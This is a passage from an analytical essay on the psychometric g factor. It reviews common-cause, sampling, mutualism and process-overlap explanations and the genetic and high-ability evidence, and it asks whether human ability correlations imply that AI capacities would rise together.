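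The personality findings that Jarrett summarises bear on some of the less academic capacities. Programming ability was unrelated to agreeableness (friendliness and willingness to cooperate) and to neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and emotionally unstable). Neuroticism is one of the traits most closely tied to unhappiness, so its lack of correlation with programming ability fits with the lack of a link between intelligence and happiness. Better programmers did tend to score higher on openness, which goes with imagination and creativity. These traits describe how people usually behave, not how well they can do something, so they are at best indirect measures of a capacity for peacemaking or invention.

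*Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* compared people who program with people who don't. The programmers did better on the harder problems about patterns of shapes, but no better on verbal or numerical reasoning. If programming skill simply reflected g, we would expect them to do better on all three. The comparison also doesn't show whether programming improved their reasoning about shapes, or whether people who were already good at it were more likely to take up programming.

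## Competing explanations of why mental tests correlate

The correlations among people's scores on mental tests are evidence about other minds only if whatever produces them in people can also exist in those minds. Psychologists broadly agree that the correlations exist but disagree about their cause. The argument is hard to follow because people use the letter g for both a statistic and its supposed cause.

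### Summary or cause

Hardly anyone disputes g as a statistic that summarises the positive correlations among mental tests (the positive manifold). In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) accept g in this sense as well established, although they try to explain the correlations without any general cause. They reject g as a quantity inside people that makes those who have more of it do better on every test.

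Their later review, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017), calls a factor "reflective" if it causes the measurements and "formative" if it only summarises them. Temperature is reflective. If somebody reads cheap thermometers in many different places, the readings will correlate, and factor analysis will recover a single factor, the temperature that causes them. An economic index is formative because it summarises many correlated figures without causing them. Factor analysis can't show whether g is reflective or formative.

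The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g as a cause in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. Gould noted that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all increased over the same ten years. Their correlations would yield a strong first principal component, but nobody would infer a common cause from it. He also pointed out that in the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had described test scores with several separate factors, such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation, and no general factor. The two descriptions are equally valid mathematically.

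Thurstone's separate abilities also correlated with each other, and he later accepted that there might be a higher-order general factor, which weakens the point about him. The charge of reification is a good objection to inferring a cause from factor analysis alone, but it doesn't show that there is no cause. People were right to think temperature was real long before anyone could explain it as the motion of molecules.

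### A single common cause

Spearman thought that g was real. He compared it to a mental energy that powers many separate engines, one for each kind of task. In his model, g is the only thing that different tests have in common, so no two tests should correlate among people with equal g. Larger data sets refuted this. Object assembly and block design, for example, correlate more strongly than their g loadings predict.

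The American psychologist Arthur Jensen defended a later version, most fully in *The g Factor* (1998). This version puts broad abilities between g and the tests, so two spatial tests can share a spatial ability as well as g. Jensen suspected that g was the speed or efficiency with which a brain processes information. His analogy was two electric motors that run off one battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow at the same rate, so their performance correlates perfectly even though they share no parts and one can keep running if the other breaks.

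Spearman's explanation, that a single property of the brain contributes to every mental ability, would best support the premise that AI capacities will rise together, because improving that property would improve every ability at once. However, nobody has identified the property. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds), brain size, neural efficiency and the brain's capacity to rewire itself. All of these seem related to intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Brain size, for example, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults, according to Tredoux (2025), who is sympathetic to Spearman, so it accounts for about 16% of the variance. Van der Maas and colleagues consider the failure to agree on a cause after a century of looking the theory's main weakness. The theory could still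 be right, since a general property of brains might consist of many small properties that are hard to measure together.

### Sampling from a pool of elements

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. In his model, a mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

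Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each with a variance of one across people. One test uses 400 of them, another uses 900, and a person's score on each is the sum of the elements it uses. On average the two tests share 0.4 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 360 elements, so the covariance of the scores (their correlation before anyone standardises it) is 360. The standard deviations are the square roots of 400 and 900, which are 20 and 30. The correlation is therefore 360/(20 × 30) = 0.6. In general, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their expected correlation is

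√(p₁p₂).

This equals √p₁ × √p₂. The tests therefore correlate as if each had a loading of √p on a single common factor, about 0.63 for the first test and 0.95 for the second. A researcher who fitted Spearman's model to these scores would find a good fit and might conclude that the correlations had a single cause.

Tredoux replies that Thomson's explanation only seems to do without general ability. The formula requires that any element can help with any test, which makes each element a small piece of general ability. Thomson also has to assume that each test has a "richness", the fraction of the pool of elements it uses, and this is a g loading under another name. Tredoux adds that if it is wrong to treat one g as a real thing, it is no better to treat many small ones that way.

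Tredoux is right about what the formula requires. If half the elements served only verbal tests and the other half only spatial ones, verbal and spatial scores would be uncorrelated. But the two theories still differ in substance, because Thomson's elements are independent, so a person with one strong element is no more likely to have another. On his theory, tests correlate because they draw on many of the same elements, and there is no single source of ability for a biologist to discover or an engineer to enlarge.

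Jensen and the British psychologist Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, though one would expect them to use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave others intact. In the example above, though, an injury that wiped out all 400 elements behind the first test would also remove 360 of the 900 behind the second, so it would almost certainly impair the second ability too. One of Jensen's two motors could fail without damaging the other.

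These objections count against Thomson's simple version, in which every element is equally likely to serve any test. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all the findings behind the objections are robust. They also think some overlap between tests is inevitable, because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing. Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, look narrow but may need several abilities at once, which would explain their high loading on g.

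### Shalizi's simulations and Dalliard's reply

Cosma Shalizi revived Thomson's argument in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He first argued that a high percentage of variance explained is not evidence of a common cause. In 1,000 simulations, he generated random positive correlations among five imaginary variables that had no common cause. On average, one factor explained 47% of the variance, which is within the usual range for real mental tests.

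When every pair of tests correlates at r, a common factor explains a share r of the variance. Random correlations spread between 0 and 1 should therefore give a share of about 50%. When Shalizi limited them to the range from 0 to 0.5, the average share fell to 29%, fairly close to the midpoint of 25%. So the share of variance explained by g mostly reflects how large the correlations are, and their size doesn't show what causes them.

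Shalizi's other simulation used a variant of Thomson's model. He invented eleven tests, the number in one edition of the Wechsler scale. Each drew on between 154 and 479 abilities from a common pool of 500, and on between 26 and 473 abilities that no other test used. There were 2,766 abilities in all, each independent of the others, and only three entered all eleven tests. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people random amounts of each ability and calculated each test score by adding up the abilities that test drew on. A single factor explained 48% of the variance in the scores, and a standard statistical check found no sign that more than one factor was needed.

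When Shalizi repeated the simulation 1,000 times with new random draws, the average was 29%, so the first result was on the high side. He also admits that his invented tests pass the single-factor check too easily, since real intelligence tests fail it. The simulation is therefore not a realistic model of the mind, and he doesn't offer it as one, but it does show that thousands of independent abilities can look like one g.

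Shalizi also claims that tests correlate because psychologists reject tests that don't. The strongest part of the reply by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, is that several psychologists tried to measure independent abilities and failed. The makers of the revised Woodcock–Johnson battery of 1989 thought g had no psychological relevance, yet all 29 of their subtests correlated positively, at between 0.05 and 0.73. In a Minnesota study of twins and their families, people took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive. J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 separate abilities, did report that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. But most of his subjects were university students, and when a later researcher corrected for range restriction and other artefacts, all the correlations were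 positive.

This seems to settle the dispute over test selection in Dalliard's favour. It has no bearing on the simulations, and Dalliard accepts that sampling and a unitary g explain the correlations equally well.

Dalliard also argues that if g were only a sum of whatever a battery sampled, different batteries should yield different g's. Wendy Johnson and colleagues found that they yield nearly the same one. Thomson's theory can also explain this result if the batteries draw at random on the same pool. The formula √(p₁p₂) then applies to any pair of tests, including pairs from different batteries, so one factor fits them all. The finding rules out only versions of the theory in which different batteries draw on different parts of the mind.

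Dalliard regards the choice between sampling and a unitary g as largely "a distinction without a difference". Height is a sum of the lengths of many bones, yet people really do differ in height. This is a convincing reply to someone who denies that g is useful for describing people. An employer who wants to predict how well applicants will learn a job doesn't need to know whether g is a single capacity or the combined effect of many processes. But the distinction matters for predicting whether a differently built mind would show the same correlations, because such a mind might have the single capacity without the many processes, or the reverse.

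### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation that doesn't require a common cause. In their analogy, the lakes in a region that have cleaner water also have more kinds of fish and plants. No underlying "lake energy" is needed to explain this, because the plants, fish and water quality affect each other, so an advantage in one spreads to the rest. The researchers suggest that mental abilities develop in the same way. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child form better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

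The model borrows its equations from population biology. Let xᵢ be a person's level of ability i. It changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first term is growth that the ability achieves by itself. It starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off at a limit Kᵢ, at a pace set by aᵢ. The second term is the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. The limits differ between people, but the strengths are the same for everybody.

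The researchers simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The limits averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a person's limit for one ability was unrelated to their limits for the others. Without any help between abilities, the final scores did not correlate. With every Mᵢⱼ set at just 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a model with one common factor fitted the scores well. A third simulation, with no mutual help but with limits that correlated at 0.5, produced similar results. Anyone who saw only the final scores would have trouble telling whether a common cause or mutual help had produced them.

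Some algebra shows how such weak links have such a large effect. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

that is, when each ability has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest. With sixteen abilities and links of 0.05, the average ability ends up at 12 instead of 3, and any two abilities correlate at 0.51. Now suppose one person's limit for a single ability is one unit higher. That ability ends up 1.14 units higher, but each of the others gains only 0.19, a sixth as much. The correlations are substantial because each ability gets a small push from fifteen others. No single ability has much power to pull up the rest.

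The links don't need to be equal, or even all positive. When the researchers drew the link strengths at random and about a fifth came out negative, the positive manifold remained. When they divided the abilities into four groups, with links of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, they got a hierarchy like the one in real tests, with four broad factors and a general factor above them. Weakening the links between groups makes the broad factors more independent, and removing those links makes the general factor disappear.

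In this model, the strength of the links between abilities determines both how closely the abilities correlate and whether their growth stops. If all sixteen abilities help each other equally, they all grow without limit once the links reach one fifteenth, or about 0.067. Van der Maas and colleagues call this unrealistic and keep the links below that level. They wrote their equations to describe child development, so the equations are not evidence that a machine could grow this way.

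There is some direct evidence that abilities help each other grow. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which growth in vocabulary benefited matrix reasoning, and the reverse. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that if this were why abilities correlate, the correlations should be weak in small children and grow with age. He finds instead that g is stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have disputed the premises of his criticisms. If Gignac's data hold up, a defender of mutualism would have to say that most of the mutual help happens very early.

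### Process overlap

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Van der Maas and colleagues describe it as a new version of the sampling model. In Thomson's version, all elements have the same standing. Kovacs and Conway distinguish specialised processes, such as those for language or spatial relations, from executive processes, which direct attention and keep information in working memory. A vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle use different specialised processes but share some executive ones. In this theory, g is formative, meaning that it is an index of how well these overlapping processes work, and no single process is common to all tests.

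The theory also differs from Thomson's in how processes combine. Thomson's elements add up, so a person can make up for weakness in some with strength in others, whereas Kovacs and Conway multiply the chances of completing each step. Suppose solving a puzzle takes a spatial step that a person gets right 90% of the time and an attention step that they manage 50% of the time. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfecting the spatial step would raise this only to 50%, while perfecting the attention step would raise it to 90%. Many tasks require executive processes, so weakness in these processes is a bottleneck that lowers a person's performance on all of those tasks.

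This fits the close correlation between g and working memory capacity. Even Shalizi grants that if g corresponds to anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity. Unlike Thomson's original model, the theory also allows damage to a specialised process to ruin one ability while leaving the others intact.

The explanations are compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues think sampling, mutual reinforcement between abilities, and some especially central abilities probably all contribute, and have combined the three in one network model. In that model, working memory could correlate almost perfectly with g simply because it has more or stronger links than other abilities.

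### Genetic evidence

If the correlations came only from schooling or test-taking habits, we wouldn't expect the same genes to be involved in different abilities. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, using DNA and scores on seven short tests from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from about 11,000 to 332,000. The researchers estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic variants that go with high scores on one test also go with high scores on another.

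The genetic correlations between the seven tests were all positive and averaged 0.53, while the ordinary correlations averaged only 0.23. Brief tests contain a lot of random error, which lowers ordinary correlations much more than genetic ones. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance, which includes only the differences in scores due to the measured genes. The share was 95% for a test of switching between numbers and letters, but only 9% for reaction time. The low figure for reaction time is some evidence against the idea that g is simply mental speed, though pressing a button quickly is a crude measure of how efficiently a brain works. In a separate Scottish sample, nearly 7,000 people took four different tests, and the genetic correlations averaged 0.52.

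The correlations therefore have a partly genetic basis, which makes it hard to dismiss g as a mere artefact of arithmetic. It is much less clear that they have a single cause. Shalizi had already argued that Thomson's model can produce a heritable g, since a sum of heritable abilities is itself heritable. He compared this to adding a person's height to the level of fat in their blood. Both are heritable, so their sum is too, but the sum is meaningless. His argument accounts for heritability but doesn't fully explain the new finding that the same genetic variants are associated with different abilities. Sampling theory can explain that as well, if the variants affect elements that several tests use. In a mutualist model, a variant that helps one ability would indirectly help the rest.

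The pattern for individual variants is more informative. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 places in the genome associated with the general genetic factor. They checked whether each was related to the seven tests in the proportions expected if it acted through that factor, and 27 were. In the mutualism simulation, a variant that raised the limit for one ability would have an effect six times as large on that ability as on any other. A check like this should detect such an imbalance if the data are good enough. The result therefore favours the view that variants affect many abilities directly, but it doesn't show whether they act through one property of the brain or through parts that many abilities use. De la Fuente and colleagues say their findings are not enough to determine what causes the positive manifold.

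### Factor models against network models

Recent studies have tried to settle the question statistically by comparing factor models with network models. A network model has no hidden factors. Each test is a point, and a line joins two tests if they still correlate after controlling for all the others. *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020) reanalysed Wechsler data and found support for a network interpretation, with networks that replicated across samples. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) applied network models to a different battery, the fourth Woodcock–Johnson, in people aged 9 to 19.

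Jensen's version of g theory is a higher-order model, in which g affects the tests only through broad abilities such as verbal ability and processing speed. In the rival bi-factor model, g affects each test directly, alongside narrower factors that are independent of it. The bi-factor model makes less sense as a theory of g, yet it fits real data better in more than 90% of comparisons. Kan and colleagues used simulations to explain why. The bi-factor model might be true, the measures of fit might be biased towards it, or both models might be wrong.

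To test whether the measures of fit are biased, the researchers took a higher-order model, a bi-factor model and a network model of the fifteen Wechsler subtests. They generated 1,000 sets of artificial scores for 1,425 people from each model, then fitted all three models to all 3,000 sets. The measures turned out not to be biased. When the higher-order model had generated the scores, it came out best on one standard measure every time. When the bi-factor model had generated them, it fitted almost perfectly, which it doesn't do with real data. When the network model had generated them, the bi-factor model always fitted better than the higher-order model but still imperfectly, as it does with real data.

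That makes the network a serious candidate, but the study compared only three models of one battery. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that a higher-order model with a few more connections might fit as well, and that statistical analysis alone can never uncover the true mechanism. A network that fits test scores isn't direct evidence for mutualism either, because its lines show which tests go together in a group of people, not whether one ability helped another to grow.

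Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Than "Just g"?* for both a reflective g, associated mainly with abstract reasoning, and a formative g, associated mainly with acquired knowledge. They describe their genetic evidence for the distinction as weak, and other researchers would need to replicate it before it could strongly support the distinction.

These explanations are hard to distinguish mainly because very different mechanisms can produce the same table of correlations. A mutualism model with equal links implies exactly the same table as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Shalizi makes the same point about sampling in his notebook page *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) and suggests, only as an idea for a test, looking at the shape of the data instead. If one factor lies behind eleven tests, people's scores should fall along a single line apart from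 noise, whereas Thomson's model does not require this. A more direct approach is to change one ability and see what happens to the others.

### What each model implies for other minds

If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and somebody raises one of them by a standard deviation, the models imply sharply different results.

How much an improvement in one ability raises a second depends on why the two correlate. With a common cause and equal loadings, the second rises as much as the first if the improvement is in the shared resource, and not at all if it is in something specific to the first. In Thomson's model, an even improvement in all the elements behind the first ability that raises it by one standard deviation raises the second by half a standard deviation, because the second shares half of its elements with the first. In the mutualism simulation, where the correlation was 0.51, raising the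 limit for one ability lifts any other by only a sixth as much. Under process overlap, the effect depends on whether the improvement removes a bottleneck that the two abilities share. Even an accurate human correlation between design ability and, say, military strategy would therefore not be enough to predict how far a gain in one would carry over to the other.

Someone who rejects g as a cause still has to accept the human correlations and may expect similar ones in other minds, but under different conditions. Under Jensen's explanation, whether an AI system's abilities correlate would depend on whether a single resource lies behind them all. Under Thomson's, it would depend on how far the system's tasks reuse the same parts, and under mutualism, on how the system learned.

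The common cause also has to vary between systems. If every system in a group ran on identical batteries, the batteries could not make their scores correlate, however much each ability depended on them. Specialised training can also hide a correlation. Shalizi remarks that positive correlations are easiest to find when researchers leave out people who have trained for particular tests, and AI developers often train their systems for particular tasks.

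| Model | Why human abilities correlate | What another mind would have to share with ours | When its abilities could come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All abilities depend on one quantity, such as neural efficiency | One resource behind every ability, in amounts that differ from system to system | All systems have the same amount, or they differ mainly in specialised parts |
| Sampling | Tasks use overlapping sets of many independent elements | Reusable parts, many of which serve any two tasks | Each task has its own dedicated parts |
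| Mutualism | Abilities help each other to develop | A period of learning in which progress in one ability helps the others | Abilities develop separately, or compete for the same capacity |
| Process overlap | Many tasks depend on the same limited executive processes | Limits on attention or working memory that hold back most tasks | These limits no longer matter, and something different holds back each task |

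## What a correlation among people implies about systems beyond the human range

Whichever explanation of g is right, using g to argue that the capacities of AI systems will rise together means extrapolating from people to systems far more able than any person. Even among people, abilities are correlated but fall well short of strictly tracking one another.

### Comparing two people

Suppose we pick two people at random and ask whether the one with more design ability is also the better strategist. If both traits are normally distributed and correlate at r, the answer is yes with probability

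1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. To see why, subtract one person's two scores from the other's. The two differences also correlate at r, and we want to know whether they have the same sign. They behave like the components of a randomly pointing arrow along two directions, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The two components have opposite signs with probability equal to that angle divided by π. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the signs disagree a third of the time.

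If design skill and strategic skill correlate at r = 0.3, the better designer in a pair is also the better strategist about 60% of the time. This rises to 67% at r = 0.5 and 86% at r = 0.9, compared with 50% by chance. Reaching 99% would require a correlation of about 0.9995.

Strict tracking allows no exceptions, so for normally distributed traits no correlation below 1 is enough. Even a perfect correlation may not be enough, because strict tracking also requires at least proportionate gains. If H is always equal to G + 100, the two correlate perfectly, but raising G by 10%, from 100 to 110, raises H by only 5%, from 200 to 210. When the traits aren't normally distributed, strict tracking can hold without a perfect correlation. If ten systems have G of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and H is the square of G, the correlation is 0.97, yet a system with more G always has at least proportionately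 more H. The correlation coefficient measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for strict tracking.

### Weak slopes and bent lines

None of this defeats the premise, which needs only loose tracking: enough design ability has to guarantee any given level of the valued capacity. Suppose we measure design ability G and a valued capacity H in standard deviations from the human average, and that

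H = rG + e,

where r is the correlation among people and e is the amount by which an individual deviates from the line. Suppose also that the line continues without limit above the human range, and that no system ever deviates from it by more than 4. Then any system with G above (y + 4)/r has H above y. A weak correlation makes the required level of G higher, but it doesn't make it infinite.

| Correlation among people | Above the human range | G that guarantees an H above 10 |
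|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The line continues | 140 |
| 0.3 | The line continues | 46.7 |
| 0.9 | The line continues | 15.6 |
| 0.9 | H stops rising once G passes 4 | None |

Chalmers allows for a weak link of this kind. In one of his examples, G must increase a thousandfold for H to increase a hundredfold. If G grows by 10% per generation, the explosion in H still happens, but H takes 73 generations to increase a hundredfold, while G takes 49.

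The limit on deviations doesn't have to be exact. If e is normally distributed, any shortfall is possible, so loose tracking fails on a strict reading. But with r = 0.3 and G at 46.7, only about one system in 70,000 would have an H below 10. Deviations that grow with G would be a much bigger problem. If some kinds of system turn extra design ability into better strategy and others don't, the gap between them widens as G rises, and no level of G guarantees a high H. People don't differ that much, but they are all built in roughly the same way.

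In the last row of the table, the correlation is high but loose tracking fails completely. Only about one person in 32,000 has a G above 4, so the bend in the line hardly affects the correlation among people, which stays at almost exactly 0.9. A sample of 10,000 people would probably contain nobody beyond the bend. Yet H can never exceed 7.6, the sum of the line's value at the bend (3.6) and the largest possible deviation (4).

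The argument therefore depends on the extrapolation, and the size of the human correlation matters little. Human data can't support the extrapolation, because there are no people to test at a G of 46.7 and because IQ scores are essentially ranks converted into standard deviations. About one person in 800 billion would score seven standard deviations above average, and fewer people than that have ever lived. A score of 46.7 has no clear meaning. To say that the line continues, we would need a measure of ability whose units still mean something above the human range. The choice of units also affects the answer. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

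Human data can at least show whether the line relating one ability to another already bends near the top of the human range. A bend there would be a bad sign for the premise that AI capacities will rise together, while finding none would be mildly encouraging.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman found some evidence that the correlations between test scores change near the top of the human range. Scores correlated less strongly among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. In 1927 he proposed that mental tests in general correlate less, and depend less on g, among more able people. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

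Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989, using the norming samples for the Wechsler tests for adults and children. According to Detterman, Thompson and Plomin, the correlations among subtests were more than twice as large in the low-IQ groups as in the high-IQ groups.

Other studies have found smaller differences. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (2021) describes an analysis in which researchers split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. The first principal component of seven other tests explained 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If every pair of tests correlated equally, the correlations would be about 0.34 and 0.26. Range restriction lowers the correlations in both halves, so only the difference between the halves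 is evidence for the law.

The largest review, *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017), combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research. It found that both the average correlation between tests and the average loading on g fall as ability rises. The effect stayed nearly constant over the century.

Critics mostly doubt that the effect is real, and their best argument concerns the tests. If a test has too many easy questions, the most able people all get nearly full marks, which hides the differences between them. This lowers the correlations in that group, even if their abilities are as closely related as anyone else's. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) created three artificial data sets. One obeyed Spearman's law. The other two did not, but one imitated tests with too many easy questions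 and the other imitated a skewed selection of people. A modern statistical method did not clearly show which data set obeyed the law. They also note that only slightly more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed the law.

Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that illness, low motivation or confusion about the language could have the same effect. A child with a fever does badly on every test. If such children are concentrated in the low-scoring group, test scores correlate more strongly there, for reasons unrelated to how ability is organised.

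The evidence from children is mixed. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. The first principal component explained more of the variance in the less able half at every age, but the difference was significant only at age seven, and mainly among girls. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, used a much larger sample of 17,979 American children, who were tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. Of their 34 estimates, 26 showed diminishing returns to g, two showed increasing returns and six showed no significant effect. In reading, the effect was no longer significant after second grade.

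So the law is probably real but weak, and its bearing on the premise depends on why the correlations fall. In the equation H = rG + e, the correlation might be lower among able people because the line gets flatter at high G or because they deviate from it more. Only flattening suggests that H will eventually stop rising. Larger deviations would make individual systems harder to predict, but enough G could still guarantee any level of H, as long as the deviations didn't keep growing.

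Bardach and colleagues did estimate the flattening, and their figures show how little it can tell us about higher levels. For mathematics in fifth grade, the coefficient was 0.843 on g and −0.120 on the square of g. If g is in standard deviations, the predicted mathematics score is

0.843g − 0.120g².

This curve rises until g is about 3.5 and then turns downwards. It predicts about the same score for a child five standard deviations above average as for a child two standard deviations above average. At five standard deviations the predicted score is 1.2, whereas a straight line with the same loading would predict 4.2. The downturn is unreliable, because a sample of this size would include only about four children with a g above 3.5. The curve and the line predict similar scores for most children but very different scores for children far above the range of the data.

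The law also fits process overlap theory, in which abilities share limits on attention and working memory. Bardach and colleagues mention theories in which such general limits constrain low scorers more than high scorers. If so, the abilities of a system without those limits might correlate even less, and the correlations do seem weaker among newer AI models.

### Achievement within the top 1%

Spearman's law describes test scores, and tests with too few hard questions can distort the pattern. A better way to check whether the relationship changes at high ability is to follow very able people for decades and see what they achieve. The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, and it has followed more than 5,000 people. By age 13, most of them had taken the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for 17- and 18-year-olds. The test was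 hard enough at that age to reveal differences between children who would all have got nearly full marks a few years later.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) write in *Intellectual Precocity* that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%. They divided over 2,300 people from the top 1% into four groups by combined scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the test. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were more likely than those in the lowest to have earned a doctorate, published scientific or literary work, obtained a patent, or reached the top 5% of incomes. The lowest group still did far better than the general population.

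Education alone doesn't seem to explain this. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) grouped 1,586 people from the same study, all in the top 1%, by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. In each group, the proportion with a patent or a scientific publication rose with their mathematics score at age 13.

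The advantage seems to extend further up. Among 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had earned doctorates, compared with fewer than 2% of the general population, and 15% held patents, compared with about 1%. Lubinski and Benbow report that these people had also achieved more at work and creatively than participants who were only in the top 1%.

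Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little consistent evidence that intelligence stops helping creativity above a certain threshold, as some psychologists have argued. Several of the studies that claimed to find a threshold had small samples, and they didn't agree on where it was. Even J. P. Guilford, who popularised the idea, couldn't confirm it. Finnish data on the general population suggest the same conclusion. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reports another team's finding that about 7% of men with the highest score on the army's test of visual reasoning were inventors, compared with fewer than 1% of men below the median.

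This is the best human evidence that the line doesn't bend early, and it concerns science and invention, which are close both to design ability and to some of the capacities we care about. But holding at least one patent is a crude measure of inventiveness, and the participants differed in more than ability. Wai and Brown describe research in which people who had more opportunities to study science and technology before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after the researchers made some allowance for mathematical ability. The top 1 in 10,000 also begins only 3.7 standard deviations above average, so the line could continue that far and still level off at 4.

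### Do the highest earners have the highest ability?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to show the kind of levelling off that would worry a supporter of the premise. The study compared 59,387 Swedish men's scores on a military intelligence test, taken at 18 or 19, with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45 (Fortune, 2023). Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. Men in the top 1% scored slightly lower than those just below them. The researchers concluded that luck and family resources probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

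Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish data and found no plateau. The military test and the age range for earnings were much the same, and the two countries' graphs look very similar below the top tenth of earners. In Finland, however, average ability rose more steeply near the top. Of the top 1% of earners, 29% had scored in the highest of the army's nine bands. Terviö later found a similar pattern in Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the study covered more than 350,000 men in each country. Men in the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores.

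Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggested that business owners may report some income as capital gains, or that future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously, but called the difference a mystery. In its summary of the Swedish study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the data covered only men, one country and cognitive skills.

Ability could keep raising earnings even if the Swedish plateau is real. The Swedish researchers grouped men by earnings and looked at their average ability, whereas the premise concerns what happens to other capacities as ability rises, and the two relationships can have quite different shapes. Suppose a man's earnings depend partly on ability and partly on luck, and a few men are enormously lucky, for example because they joined the right company early. The very top earners will then mostly be lucky men, and their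 average ability may be no higher than that of the men just below them. Each extra point of ability could still raise a man's expected earnings by the same amount. Terviö also grouped the Finnish men by ability, and their average earnings rose across the whole range, slightly faster at the top.

### Why the best at one thing is rarely the best at another

The same reasoning explains why the top scorer on one trait is usually not the top scorer on another, even when the two correlate strongly and the relationship is linear throughout. Among 10,000 people whose scores for design and strategy are normally distributed, the best designer will on average be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean in design. That person's expected strategy score is only r times as far above the mean, where r is the correlation between the two scores.

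| Correlation between design and strategy | Best designer's expected score for strategy | Rank that score would have among 10,000 | Chance that the best designer is also the best strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | About 1,200th | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | About 270th | 2% |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | About 3rd | 30% |

The best designer's skill at design raises their expected skill at strategy, but they are no more likely than anyone else to have a large positive deviation e. Thousands of people are somewhat worse at design, and a few of them will happen to have a very large e. With a correlation of 0.5, one of those few is almost always the best strategist. A larger group has more such people, so for any correlation below 1, the chance that one person is best at both falls towards zero as the group grows.

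The most able participants in the American study show this kind of unevenness. Lubinski and Benbow plotted the mathematical and verbal scores of two groups of children who were in the top 1 in 10,000 on at least one of these measures. Some who reached that level in mathematics had even more impressive verbal scores, while others had verbal scores only around the cutoff for the top 1%. Children who were better at mathematics tended to distinguish themselves later in science and technology, and those who were better with words tended to do so in literature and the humanities.

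A developer who chose the system that was best at designing AI from among thousands therefore shouldn't expect it to be the best strategist too. But the premise requires only that enough design ability brings a high level of strategic ability. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the best designer among 10,000 people would be expected to score higher on strategy than about 97% of them.

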